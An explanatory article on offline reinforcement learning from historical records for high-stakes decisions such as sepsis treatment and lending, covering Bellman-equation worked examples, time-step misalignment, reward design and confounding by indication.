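# Offline reinforcement learning from historical outcome data: safety and reliability in high-stakes decision support

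## How offline reinforcement learning turns past cases into recommendations

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that uses a fixed set of past cases to compute a rule for making a series of decisions. Each case records what the decision-maker knew at each point, what they did, and how things turned out. The rule gives a recommendation for any situation someone enters, including situations that the past cases barely cover. The program computes this rule without trying anything on new patients or borrowers, whereas most reinforcement learning programs learn by acting, observing the result and adjusting.

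Offline reinforcement learning is worth using only when decisions come in a series. A doctor treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs, chooses fluids and drugs repeatedly over several days. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that each choice affects both the patient's later health and the treatments still available. A dose that seems to help at first may cause problems days later.

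### The vocabulary

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the basic terms with a sepsis example, using the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients divided into four-hour steps. The *state* is the information in the record at the time of a decision, here 47 items such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. The *action* is the choice made. The study allowed five levels of intravenous fluid and five of vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), giving 25 possible actions at each step. The *reward* is a number that scores what follows. In this study it was zero until the last step, then plus 100 if the patient lived and minus 100 if not.

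A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *behaviour policy* is the one that produced the past cases. Here it is the habits of the intensive-care doctors, which nobody wrote down as a rule. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step it takes to arrive. In the sepsis study, γ was 0.95 and the average stay was 13 steps, so a survival worth 100 at the end of an average stay counts for about 51 at the start. A survival after six steps counts for about 74, so this setting favours quick recoveries, even if nobody intended this.

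The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the total reward expected from taking that action and then following a given policy. If the Q-values for the best possible policy are known, the recommended action is the one with the highest Q-value in the current state, so the main task is to estimate those values.

That work usually models decisions as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor, the distribution of starting states, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action. Its central assumption is that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so earlier events matter only as far as the present state records them. This is a strong assumption for a patient on vasopressors, because the total dose since admission may matter as well as the last dose. Gottesman and colleagues showed that the way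 states are defined can greatly change the learned policy. They sorted patients' current measurements into 100 groups, used the group as the state, and learned a policy. When they repeated the sorting from four other random starting points, with the same patients and algorithm, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26 percent of treatment choices.

### Two decisions, worked by hand

The equation at the centre of the method is the Bellman optimality equation, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give in this form:

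$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Here *s* is the state, *a* the action, *r* the immediate reward and *s′* the next state. E is the average over possible next states, weighted by their probability, and "max" means the value of the best action available there. The equation defines an action's value as its immediate reward plus the average discounted value of the best action in the next state.

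For example, an invented ward has records of 200 patients, all unstable in the morning. A doctor gives each patient a drug or withholds it. By evening each patient is stable or unstable, and the doctor chooses again. The reward comes after the evening decision and is 1 if the patient survives and 0 if the patient dies. The discount factor γ is set to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Morning action | Evening state | Evening action | Patients | Survivors |
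|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give | Stable | Give | 50 | 35 |
| Give | Stable | Withhold | 10 | 9 |
| Give | Unstable | Give | 20 | 12 |
| Give | Unstable | Withhold | 20 | 8 |
| Withhold | Stable | Give | 10 | 7 |
| Withhold | Stable | Withhold | 30 | 27 |
| Withhold | Unstable | Give | 50 | 30 |
| Withhold | Unstable | Withhold | 10 | 4 |

The calculation starts with the evening decision because no other decision follows it. Of the 60 stable patients who got the drug, 42 survived, which gives a Q-value of 0.70. Of the 40 stable patients who did not get it, 36 survived (0.90). Among unstable patients, 42 of 70 survived with the drug (0.60) and 12 of 30 survived without it (0.40). The best evening choice is therefore to withhold the drug from stable patients (0.90) and give it to unstable patients (0.60). The Markov assumption permits these calculations to pool patients with different morning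 histories.

Of the 100 patients who got the drug in the morning, 60 were stable by evening and 40 were not, so the Q-value of giving it is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.78. Of the 100 who did not get it, 40 became stable and 60 did not, so the Q-value of withholding it is 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.72. The recommendation is to give the drug in the morning, then stop it in patients who have stabilised and continue it in the rest. Estimated survival under this policy is 78 percent, compared with the ward's actual 66 percent.

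A simple comparison of survival rates would have favoured withholding the morning dose, since 64 percent of patients who got it survived, compared with 68 percent of those who did not. But doctors who had started the drug in the morning tended to continue it in the evening, even in patients who no longer needed it. They did so for 50 of the 60 patients who had stabilised, and those patients did worse as a result. Comparing survival by the morning choice alone wrongly attributes this harm to the morning dose. The backward calculation avoids the error because it values each morning option assuming that the best choice is made in the evening.

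Computers do the same thing in repeated passes. In *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005) split every record into entries that each contain a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The 200 patients would yield 400 entries, with the time of day as part of the state. On the first pass, their procedure, called fitted Q iteration, averages the immediate reward for each state and action. On each later pass, it averages the reward plus the discounted best value of the next state, using the previous pass's estimate of that value. The ward example needs only two passes.

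When 47 measurements describe a patient's state instead of one word, no table is big enough to cover every state, and almost no two patients share one. A regression therefore replaces the averaging and estimates the value of each action from similar cases. Ernst and colleagues used large sets of decision trees for this, while later work mostly uses neural networks. The regression also estimates values for actions that no doctor took in that state, and when such an estimate is too high, "max" selects it.

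### Prediction, imitation and learning by trial

Hospitals and banks already have many models that learn from past outcomes, and most of them are predictors. On the invented ward, a predictor would correctly find that 46 of the 100 patients who were unstable in the evening died, compared with 22 of the 100 stable ones. This shows which patients are in danger, but not whether the drug helps them. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) notes that such a prediction holds on the assumption that doctors keep treating patients as they always have, but a decision aid is meant to change how they treat them.

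*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radiotherapy for advanced lung cancer. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so an accurate model predicts short survival for them, and a doctor might reasonably withhold radiation as futile. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the doctor would be withholding it from the patients it would have helped most. They then die even sooner, which makes the prediction look excellent. The paper proves that, in a simple setting with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a past practice of treating everybody or nobody, a model can harm patients once in use while its ability to rank them by risk stays the same or improves. It also proves that a model whose stated probabilities are right both before and after its introduction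 has changed nothing, and so was no use for decisions. Predictive accuracy is therefore the wrong criterion for judging a system that recommends treatment.

Another related method is imitation, or *behavioural cloning*, which trains a model to do whatever the experts in the data did. It doesn't use rewards, so it copies bad decisions as well as good ones. In the evening, the ward's doctors gave the drug to 60 of 100 stable patients, so a clone that follows the majority gives it too and repeats the mistake. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares bounds on how far each method falls short of the best possible policy. Unless the data come from that policy, the bound for cloning contains a term that extra cases can't remove. The bound for a cautious form of offline reinforcement learning shrinks towards zero as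 cases accumulate, provided the data cover the states and actions that the best policy would visit.

With flawless expert data and no special structure in the problem, they found neither method better than the other. Offline reinforcement learning regains its advantage when rewards are sparse, such as survival at the end of a long hospital stay, or when the data are noisy. Their experiments used grid worlds, robot tasks and Atari games, where researchers can run both policies and compare their scores. Hospitals have no equivalent test, so the theory applies to medicine better than the experiments do.

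In ordinary, *online* reinforcement learning, the newest version of the policy collects the data that train the next. Many methods also reuse older data, but usually while still collecting more. An offline learner has only a fixed set of records, and Levine and colleagues illustrate the disadvantage with a result about copying a perfect teacher. Suppose the copy errs in 1 percent of the situations that the teacher's data contain. Over 20 decisions, the best available guarantee allows about 4 mistakes if the copy learned offline, and about 0.2 if it could also act and get the teacher's answers for the new situations it reached (leaving aside a constant common to both). The offline bound grows with the square of the number of decisions, while the other grows only in proportion to it. The difference arises because one wrong step can take the patient into a condition the records seldom contain,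 where the 1 percent error rate no longer holds.

In intensive care there is little choice but to accept that handicap. Online learning starts with an untrained policy and improves it through errors, which here would be doses given to people close to death. Levine and colleagues consider even a fully trained policy hard to propose to clinicians, and a partially trained one out of the question. This constraint doesn't apply to all of medicine. For example, researchers randomise the timing and content of health messages sent to people's phones, where a bad choice irritates the user.

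Lending falls in between, because the harm from experimenting is mostly financial and a lender can choose to accept it. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that Monedo, a company making small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these, 66 percent went bad, meaning the borrower missed payments for at least three months in a row, compared with 39 percent of the applications it had accepted in the normal way. That is roughly 530 more bad loans than the same number of normal approvals would have produced. In return, the company got repayment data on applicants it would normally have refused, which its regular records lack. Experimenting with prices carries a similar risk. *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit* (2022) argues for learning from past offers because a system that starts from scratch with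 live customers may set bad prices, losing the lender money and damaging its reputation.

### Two lines of descent

Statisticians and engineers arrived at this method separately. Statisticians study the *dynamic treatment regime*, a sequence of rules, one for each decision point, for choosing the next treatment from a patient's history so far. Wang and Tom (2025), in *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, credit the idea of an optimal regime to Susan Murphy (2003) and James Robins (2004). The calculation works backwards from the last decision, as in the ward example, but the rules use the whole recorded history and so don't need the Markov assumption.

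On the engineering side, offline reinforcement learning developed from Richard Bellman's dynamic programming (1957), Christopher Watkins's Q-learning (1989) and the fitted Q iteration of Ernst and colleagues, who called their setting "batch mode". That name caused confusion because "batch" also describes methods that process one block of data before collecting more. Levine and colleagues preferred "offline" in their 2020 tutorial, and that term is still in use. By then sepsis had become the standard medical test case, most visibly through the AI Clinician of 2018, which learned fluid and vasopressor doses from intensive-care records. Zhao (2026) observes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that most reinforcement learning in health care is still offline because unsafe exploration is unacceptable.

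The two traditions use the same calculations but have different requirements for the data. Ernst and colleagues state that they make no particular assumptions about how the entries were generated, which is an easy position for an engineer who can run the machine and record what it does. Wang and Tom, who are concerned with patients, list conditions that must hold for the results to be meaningful. Two of those conditions are the basis for the first two of three questions that anyone given a learned policy should ask.

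Wang and Tom use the term *positivity* for the requirement that, in every situation that occurs, each admissible treatment had some chance of being chosen. If no doctor on the ward had ever withheld the drug from a stable patient, the figure of 0.90 could not be calculated from the records, and a computer could only guess it from cases that looked similar.

*Sequential randomisation* is a condition on why doctors chose each treatment. Among patients with the same recorded history, the choice must be unrelated to how each patient would have fared under the various options. If the evening doctors withheld the drug from stable patients who also looked well in some way the chart missed, the 0.90 partly measures how well those patients were to begin with. This is called confounding, and it can't be detected from the table.

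One way to check the recommended policy without using it is to look at past patients whose care happened to match it. The calculation put survival under the policy at 78 percent. Only 30 of the 200 patients received the care it prescribes throughout the day, and 21 of them, or 70 percent, survived. It is already hard to judge statistically whether that supports the estimate or counts against it when each patient required only two decisions, and the sepsis patients required an average of 13.

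## Defining states, actions, rewards and time steps from records

The doctors on the invented ward made two decisions a day at set times, but real intensive-care records aren't divided into regular steps. They contain timestamped entries, such as a blood pressure at 08:30, a new drip rate at 09:00, and a laboratory result at 10:10 for blood drawn an hour earlier. Before training, someone has to decide which entries describe the patient, which count as choices, and where each time step begins and ends. The algorithm receives only the resulting table, so if events are in the wrong order, a better algorithm won't help because nothing in the table reveals the error.

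### The usual sepsis table

Most sepsis studies use MIMIC-III, a public database of more than 60,000 intensive-care admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012. They follow a procedure that became standard with the AI Clinician and *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017). To find the patients, researchers have to infer the onset of sepsis, because no entry marks it. An antibiotic prescription plus a sample sent for culture counts as suspected infection, and a score of 2 or more on SOFA, a scale of organ failure from 0 to 24, counts as organ damage. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), which reuses the AI Clinician's procedure, also lists the exclusions, which include patients with undocumented fluid or vasopressor intake and patients whose doctors withdrew treatment.

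The next task is to divide the records into time steps. *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the 72 hours from 24 hours before onset to 48 hours after it, divided into at most 18 four-hour windows. When a window held several readings of the same variable, Raghu and colleagues took their mean or sum, depending on the variable, and they filled gaps with values from similar records. Each window became a row of 47 numbers. The AI Clinician also sorted its rows into 750 groups and treated each group as one state, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*.

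The action consists of the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in a window, each reduced to five levels. Raghu and colleagues used zero for no drug and split the remaining doses into four equal-sized groups. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) uses fixed boundaries instead, which for a four-hour window are as follows.

| Level | Fluid in four hours | Highest vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) |
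|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | Under 500 mL | Under 0.08 |
| 2 | 500 to under 1,000 mL | 0.08 to under 0.20 |
| 3 | 1,000 to under 2,000 mL | 0.20 to under 0.45 |
| 4 | 2,000 mL or more | 0.45 or more |

This coding into 25 actions loses a lot of information. A litre of fluid given in ten minutes and a litre given over four hours are the same action, and advice to give "level 4" sets no upper limit on the dose.

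Researchers who use the same recipe and the same database still end up with different tables. The AI Clinician had 17,083 patients, Raghu and colleagues 17,898, and *Stable CDE Autoencoders* 19,418. About 13 percent of the patients died in Raghu's table, 9.2 percent in *Stable CDE Autoencoders* and 5.9 percent in Sun and Tang's, partly because the studies count deaths over different periods. To address this kind of problem, Huang, Yang and Rahmani (2025), in *MIMIC-Sepsis*, published a ready-made set of 35,239 patients from the newer MIMIC-IV database, together with the steps that produced it. Using the same set makes studies easier to compare, but a mistake in it can affect every study that uses it.

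### Pairing an action with its own effects

Dividing records into four-hour windows can mix measurements from before and after a treatment in the same state. Suppose a patient's mean blood pressure is 58 at 08:30, which is dangerously low. At 09:00 the doctor starts a vasopressor, and the pressure reads 72 at 10:00 and 74 at 11:30. The window from 08:00 to 12:00 becomes one row in the table, with an average pressure of 68 as the state and the vasopressor as the action.

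The doctor never saw a pressure of 68. Two of the three readings in that average came after the drug and are high because of it, so the state already includes the effect of the action. An algorithm searching for the best treatment at 68 will compare this patient with patients whose pressure was 68 without treatment. The treated patient was much sicker, so the algorithm will wrongly attribute the worse outcome to the drug. In other cases the error makes the treatment look better than it is, because the state doesn't show how much the patient had changed before anyone acted.

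This becomes a practical problem when a doctor uses the system. At noon, it can compute the summary for 08:00 to 12:00, and the doctor wants to know what to do next. But in the training data, the action paired with that summary had already happened by noon.

Tang and colleagues examined this error in a paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, which Emory University, where Tang works, described in May 2026. They found the misalignment in about 80 percent of the papers they reviewed on reinforcement learning for sepsis, including an earlier one of their own. In their simulations, systems trained with the misalignment recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. A misaligned policy left simulated mortality unchanged, while a correctly aligned one reduced it by 8 to 10 percent. The treatment and mortality figures come from simulated patients, so they are better evidence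 that the error matters than of how many lives correcting it would save.

Tang explains that so many people missed the error because they carried over habits from prediction. A model that predicts death at discharge can use all the data in the window because the outcome comes well after it, but a model that recommends an action can't, because the action occurs within the window. Testing won't reveal the error if the test data are misaligned in the same way.

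The repair is to shift the action index back by one step. The state for 08:00 to 12:00 then goes with the treatment given from 12:00 to 16:00, so every reading in the state comes before the action. Sun and Tang build their table this way, and so does *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026). In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020), Lu, Shahn and colleagues had already used a different repair. They ended the window at the moment of treatment and moved any later readings into the next one, and they remarked that hardly anyone in reinforcement learning did this.

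### When the repair reverses cause and effect

Shifting the index keeps future measurements out of the state, but it creates a second problem whenever doctors respond quickly. Take a patient on an insulin drip whose glucose is normal from 04:00 to 08:00, jumps to 14 mmol/L at 09:00, and who gets more insulin at 09:14. The shifted table pairs the insulin increase with the normal glucose from the early morning. It treats the high reading, which falls in the window from 08:00 to 12:00, as what happened next. A model trained on this table would learn that giving extra insulin to a patient with normal glucose raises their glucose.

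*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) measured how often grouping records into time windows reverses the order of a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it. Among 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV, staff raised the insulin after a high reading 39,342 times and cut or stopped it after a low one 2,049 times. The typical delay was 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one. Over 70 percent of these pairs fell within a single window, which reversed their order in the table, and the share grew as windows got longer.

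If a high glucose reading is equally likely at any point in the window, then by a rough calculation a response 14 minutes later falls in the same one-hour window about 77 percent of the time, and in the same four-hour window about 94 percent of the time. Averaging also hid many dangerously high and low readings and merged separate insulin decisions into one.

To test whether any of this harms patients, Frost and colleagues used a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal tests. They simulated 30 patients (ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children), using 18 for training data, six for tuning and six for the final test. They changed the simulator so that the time between insulin decisions varied at random from ten minutes to two hours. The records came from a moderately good policy, trained by trial and error in the simulator, that made the clinician's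 decisions.

They then prepared four versions of these records. One kept the natural intervals, one was resampled so that every ten minutes counted as a new decision, and two were averaged over two-hour and four-hour windows. The averaged versions already had the shifted index. On each version they trained behavioural cloning, which copies the clinician, and two cautious offline reinforcement learning methods, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning. They repeated every combination 50 times and used the resulting policies to treat the six test patients.

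Both reinforcement learning methods clearly beat the simulated clinician when trained on natural intervals. When trained on four-hour windows, all three algorithms did worse than the clinician whose records they had learned from, and up to 60 percent worse than when trained on natural intervals. Results with two-hour windows fell in between, but were no better than the clinician's. The copying method did especially badly on averaged data, with nearly all its runs ending early because the patient's glucose had become extreme.

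The ten-minute version did not reverse anything, but it still gave poor results. It splits one two-hour infusion into twelve separate decisions, so the policy learns to choose doses as if each could be changed after ten minutes. If the next change comes only after two hours, a dose meant for ten minutes runs far too long.

The most worrying result for anyone who has to approve a system is that averaging the data can inflate the estimates made beforehand. Frost and colleagues used fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates from past records how well a finished policy would do. On the natural and ten-minute data, the estimates were reasonably close to the results in the simulator. On the averaged data, the estimated returns were 1.5 to 3 times the actual returns, and the policies at best matched the clinician. The evaluation used the same distorted table as the training, so it reproduced the same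 errors. In the group's review of 50 health-care studies, 43 had resampled their data, and only three had tested a policy on people.

The simulation may exaggerate the damage. Its patients have only a few measurements, so averaging discards a larger share of the information about them. The intervals between decisions were also random, whereas real staff return sooner to a patient who worries them. Insulin doesn't represent every drug, either. But the reversal in the MIMIC-IV records doesn't depend on the simulator, and staff also adjust vasopressors within minutes.

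That leaves a builder who uses fixed windows with a choice between two errors. If state and action share a window, the state includes the action's effects. If the state comes from the window before, the table can miss the event that prompted the action and then count it as a result. Shorter windows shrink both errors without removing either. Frost and colleagues therefore recommend giving up fixed windows for decisions and starting a new step whenever a clinician actually makes one. The mathematics needs only a small change to the Bellman equation:

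$$Q^*(s_k,a_k) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_k + \gamma^{\Delta t_k}\max_{a'} Q^*(s_{k+1},a')\right]$$

Here *k* counts decisions, Δ*t* is the time until the next one, and *r* is the total reward earned in between. The discount now depends on elapsed time. With γ at 0.99 per ten minutes, as in the insulin experiment, the value of the next state is weighted at 99 percent if the next decision comes ten minutes later and about 89 percent if it comes two hours later. Engineers call this a semi-Markov decision process. Textbooks have covered it for decades, but only one of the 50 studies in the review modelled irregular decision times.

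Hospital charts record dose changes much more reliably than decisions to leave a dose alone. A doctor who looks at the monitor and does nothing has also made a decision, so researchers have to define when a decision took place.

### Choosing the length of a step

Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, explain the problem as a form of confounding. Doctors act on individual readings and their timing. Averaging discards that information, so the table is missing something that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. In their simulation, treatment became more likely when recent readings were low. Models fitted to the original time steps recovered the true effect of treatment, but models fitted to averages of 20 or 25 steps got its sign wrong. When treatment didn't depend on the readings, averaging did no harm.

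This is a reason to use short steps, and Sun and Tang tested whether they help in sepsis. They prepared four versions of the same 18,377 intensive-care stays, with steps of one, two, four and eight hours, then trained policies on each version and evaluated every policy on every version of the test data. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 otherwise, so a score can be read as a survival percentage. The doctors' score was 94.1.

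Overall, Sun and Tang found that policies with one-hour and two-hour steps performed best and most steadily when training used a fixed model of what doctors usually do, but the differences were small. On the one-hour test data, the policies with one-, two-, four- and eight-hour steps scored 95.8, 96.3, 97.6 and 93.3, and their confidence intervals all overlap. The four-hour policy's top score has an effective sample size of 26, so it is about as precise as an estimate from 26 equally weighted patients, although the test set held about 2,760. The ranking changed when they trained the model of doctors' behaviour alongside the policy.

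Short steps also make policies harder to judge. A two-day stay has 12 decisions with four-hour steps but 48 with one-hour steps, and each extra decision is another chance for the policy to differ from what the doctor did. On the data used for choosing among policies, the effective sample size was at most 80 with one-hour steps but reached over 350 with eight-hour steps. One-hour steps therefore match how doctors work most closely but leave the fewest comparable patients. Sun and Tang's results are a reason to doubt the usual four-hour step, but they don't establish that one hour is right.

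The length of the time step changes the advice. Lu and colleagues trained the same algorithm on 7,956 sepsis patients with one-hour and four-hour steps. With the longer steps, it recommended vasopressors 40 percent more often and fluid alone 34 percent less often. When they used a different type of neural network to summarise the patient's history, the longer steps mainly increased fluids instead, although no medical argument favours one network over the other.

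### Different patients, same state

Suppose two patients have the same blood pressure, lactate and heart rate at noon, but one has had a litre of fluid since admission and the other has had nine. A doctor would hesitate to give the second patient more, since too much fluid can build up in the lungs. If the table holds only current measurements, their states are identical and any policy must treat them alike. The Markov assumption usually fails in this way, which Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) call *state aliasing* in *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians reading such studies.

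When Lu and colleagues left earlier treatment out of the state, average recommended doses rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 for vasopressors and 1.7 to 3.1 for fluids, and the policy advised some vasopressor at every time point. They argue convincingly that patients who have already had a lot of treatment tend to do badly, and that doctors tend to hold back from giving them more. In a table without treatment history, those patients appear only as people who got no drug and did poorly, which makes giving the drug look good. The three earlier sepsis systems of this type that they compared with their own had all left treatment history out.

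One remedy is to add treatment history to the state. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) adds the doses from the previous four hours, and *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies* adds the total fluid so far and the highest vasopressor dose so far. Other papers use a neural network to condense the patient's whole history. But the more precisely a state describes a patient, the fewer past patients share it.

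Gaps in the record can create the same problem. Doctors order a lactate test when they are worried, not every four hours for every patient, so the fact that a test took place is evidence about the patient even before the result comes back. The common remedy is to carry the last value forward. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies* does this using past values only, then falls back on the median of the training patients. Unlike interpolating between an earlier and a later reading, this uses no future information. But carrying values forward makes a ten-hour-old lactate look fresh, and filling in the median makes a patient whom nobody thought worth testing look average. Schulam and Saria require a trustworthy model to keep both the values and the measurement times, because doctors may have acted on either. In a table, that means adding columns for whether a test took place in this window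 and how old the latest result is.

Some studies exclude patients whose records have gaps. *Pragmatic Policy Development* excludes those with irregularly sampled data, and *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations* excludes anyone with an hourly vital sign missing in the first four hours. The resulting policies have learned only from the remaining patients. Before relying on such a policy, a hospital would need some way to recognise patients who would have been excluded from its training data.

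The recorded action can also differ from the treatment the patient received. A doctor may order a litre of fluid at 09:00, a nurse may start it at 09:40 and chart it at 11:30, and the patient may go for a scan with half of it still in the bag. According to Emory University's account, staff don't always enter data in real time. A table based on orders includes treatment that patients never received, while one based on charted doses may place treatment hours late. Advice goes to the person who writes the order, but the outcome depends on what reached the patient, so a careful table keeps the time and amount of both the order and the dose given. Lu and colleagues used only admissions from 2008 to 2012 because the hospital's newer charting system recorded treatment in more detail. That is one reason they had fewer than half as many patients as most studies of the same database.

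### Choosing what to reward

Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup point out in *Reward the Reward Designer* that, unlike a game, health care has no built-in score, so someone must invent one. The simplest choice is to reward only survival. Raghu and colleagues gave plus 15 at the end if the patient lived and minus 15 if not; *medR* (2026) describes plus and minus 100 as a common standard. The size of the reward doesn't matter much when there is only one. But that reward can come after as many as 18 decisions, which makes it hard to work out which decision was responsible for it. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) gives this as the main weakness of rewarding survival alone.

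The alternative is to add surrogate rewards, which are small rewards given along the way for signs of improvement. They make learning easier, but they can change what the policy optimizes. OVISS, a study of when to start the drug vasopressin, used a reward that included minus 20 for death and plus 1 for each reduction in the dose of another vasopressor. Murray and colleagues warn that many of these small rewards could outweigh the penalty for death.

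An invented case with only those two terms and hourly decisions shows how. Patient A's dose goes up one hour and down the next for two days, which makes 24 reductions, and then the patient dies, for a total of 24 − 20 = 4. Patient B's dose comes down in three steps and the patient goes home, for a total of 3. A's treatment therefore scores higher than B's. Discounting at 0.99 per hour widens the gap, because the death comes late enough that its penalty shrinks from 20 to 12.5. A's total rises to about 6.6, while B's falls to 2.9.

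The flaw is that the reward gives credit for each reduction but no penalty for the increase before it. A reward based on the *change* in a score avoids this, because equal rises and falls cancel out. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) includes one such term, which subtracts 0.125 for each point SOFA rises and adds 0.125 for each point it falls. Without discounting, the term's total depends only on the first and last scores. That total can never exceed 3, while the reward is +15 for survival and −15 for death.

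The same reward has a second term, for lactate, of −2 × tanh(change in lactate). The tanh function flattens out for large changes, so the term can't add or subtract more than 2 in any step. The stated purpose is to stop these rewards from dominating survival. But because the cap applies to each step separately, rises and falls in lactate don't always cancel. If lactate falls by 1 in each of four steps, the term adds about 6.1 to the total reward. If lactate then rises by 4 in one step, the term subtracts only 2.0, so the total is 4.1 higher even though lactate is back where it started. Three such rounds fit into 15 steps and add about 12, which is well below the 30-point difference between survival and death but far from negligible.

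Murray and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with weights under which surrogate rewards cannot exceed the penalty for death, to check whether the benefit remains. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but rewarding survival alone also carries risks. Lu and colleagues compared a short-term reward, the change in a patient's predicted risk of death, with rewards based on long-term survival and condition at the end of the stay. The long-term rewards gave more aggressive policies, which also varied more between training runs on the same data. Even a reward that measures the right outcome can mislead if it mostly reflects how ill patients were to begin with. Rhee (2026) calls this reward-embedded confounding in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*.

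### Checks before training

Most of these errors are easy to find in the raw records but nearly impossible to find once the records have been processed. The following checks don't require a trained policy.

1. Print the original entries for about twenty patients, including some who died, beside their rows in the table. For each row, confirm that every number in the state was on the chart before the first dose in the action. Laboratory results should carry the time the doctor could read them, which may be an hour after the blood was drawn.
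2. Look for columns that contain the action. A running total of fluid belongs in the state only if it stops before the fluid whose effect the policy is meant to learn.
3. List the events that normally trigger a treatment, such as low pressure followed by a higher vasopressor dose, and count how many of these pairs fall inside one window. Count the windows with two or more dose changes as well. If either share is large, the windows are too long for the decision, and natural intervals deserve a try.
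4. Add up the reward for every past patient and sort the list. Any patient who died and ranks above a survivor needs an explanation. Then work out the most that surrogate rewards could earn over the longest stay, including by going up and down, and compare it with the gap between survival and death.
5. Write down each choice that had a reasonable alternative, such as the window length, the reward weights and the treatment history in the state, and commit to training under the alternatives too. Lu and colleagues suggest looking for the situations in which the resulting policies agree, and putting only those recommendations to clinicians for review. The list has to exist before the results do, or it becomes too easy to keep the version with the best estimate.

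## Checking whether past decisions were confounded

A table with every event in the right order can still lead to a harmful policy, because it records only how patients fared after the treatments their doctors chose. A new policy would choose differently, and the patients who got a treatment in the past may differ from those who would get it under the new policy. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, name three assumptions behind any causal estimate from such records: consistency, positivity and exchangeability.

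### What the records have to satisfy

*Consistency* means that a treated patient's recorded outcome is the one they would have had if the policy had ordered the same treatment. It fails when one label covers several treatments. For instance, the usual sepsis table doesn't separate fast infusions from slow ones, so the estimated value averages over both and may be wrong for either. Consistency also fails when one patient's treatment changes another's outcome, for example when two patients need the same ventilator.

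*Positivity*, described earlier, requires that doctors had some chance of choosing each admissible treatment. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) makes a weaker assumption for judging one particular policy. The behaviour policy must have had some chance of taking any action that the new policy might take in the same situation. Anyone with the records can check this, at least roughly, by counting.

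*Sequential exchangeability* is the condition that Wang and Tom call sequential randomisation and Namkoong and colleagues call sequential ignorability. In symbols, for every possible sequence of actions *ā* and every decision *t*:

$$A_t \perp \{R_t(\bar a),\, S_{t+1}(\bar a),\, R_{t+1}(\bar a),\, \dots,\, R_T(\bar a)\} \mid H_t$$

*A* is the action taken, and *H* is the recorded history before it. The terms in braces are the rewards and states that would follow if the patient received the sequence *ā*, and ⊥ means "is independent of". Once the history is known, the doctor's choice must provide no further information about how the patient would have done under any of the options.

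Randomisation guarantees exchangeability, but doctors don't choose treatments at random. Namkoong and colleagues think exchangeability almost always fails when the behaviour policy is unknown, because clinicians act on how a patient looks and what the patient tells them, and little of that is coded in the chart. They see the same problem in bail decisions, venture capital and even automated systems whose logs omit some inputs. Lenders also have no repayment outcomes for the applicants they refused. No test on the records can confirm either consistency or exchangeability.

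### A useful drug that looks harmful

The most common type of confounding in medicine is *confounding by indication*, where the reason for giving a treatment also affects the outcome. In a hypothetical hospital with 500 severely ill and 500 mildly ill patients, doctors give a drug to 80 percent of the severe patients and 20 percent of the mild ones.

| Patients | Given the drug | Died | Not given the drug | Died |
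|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

The drug lowers mortality among both severe and mild patients. But if the records don't contain severity, the learner has only the bottom row to work from. Treated patients die at 33 percent and untreated patients at 18 percent, so the learner withholds the drug from everyone. Mortality would then rise from 25.5 percent to 30 percent, because half of the severe patients and a tenth of the mild ones would die, although the learner predicts a fall to 18 percent. Giving everyone the drug would lower mortality to 22.5 percent.

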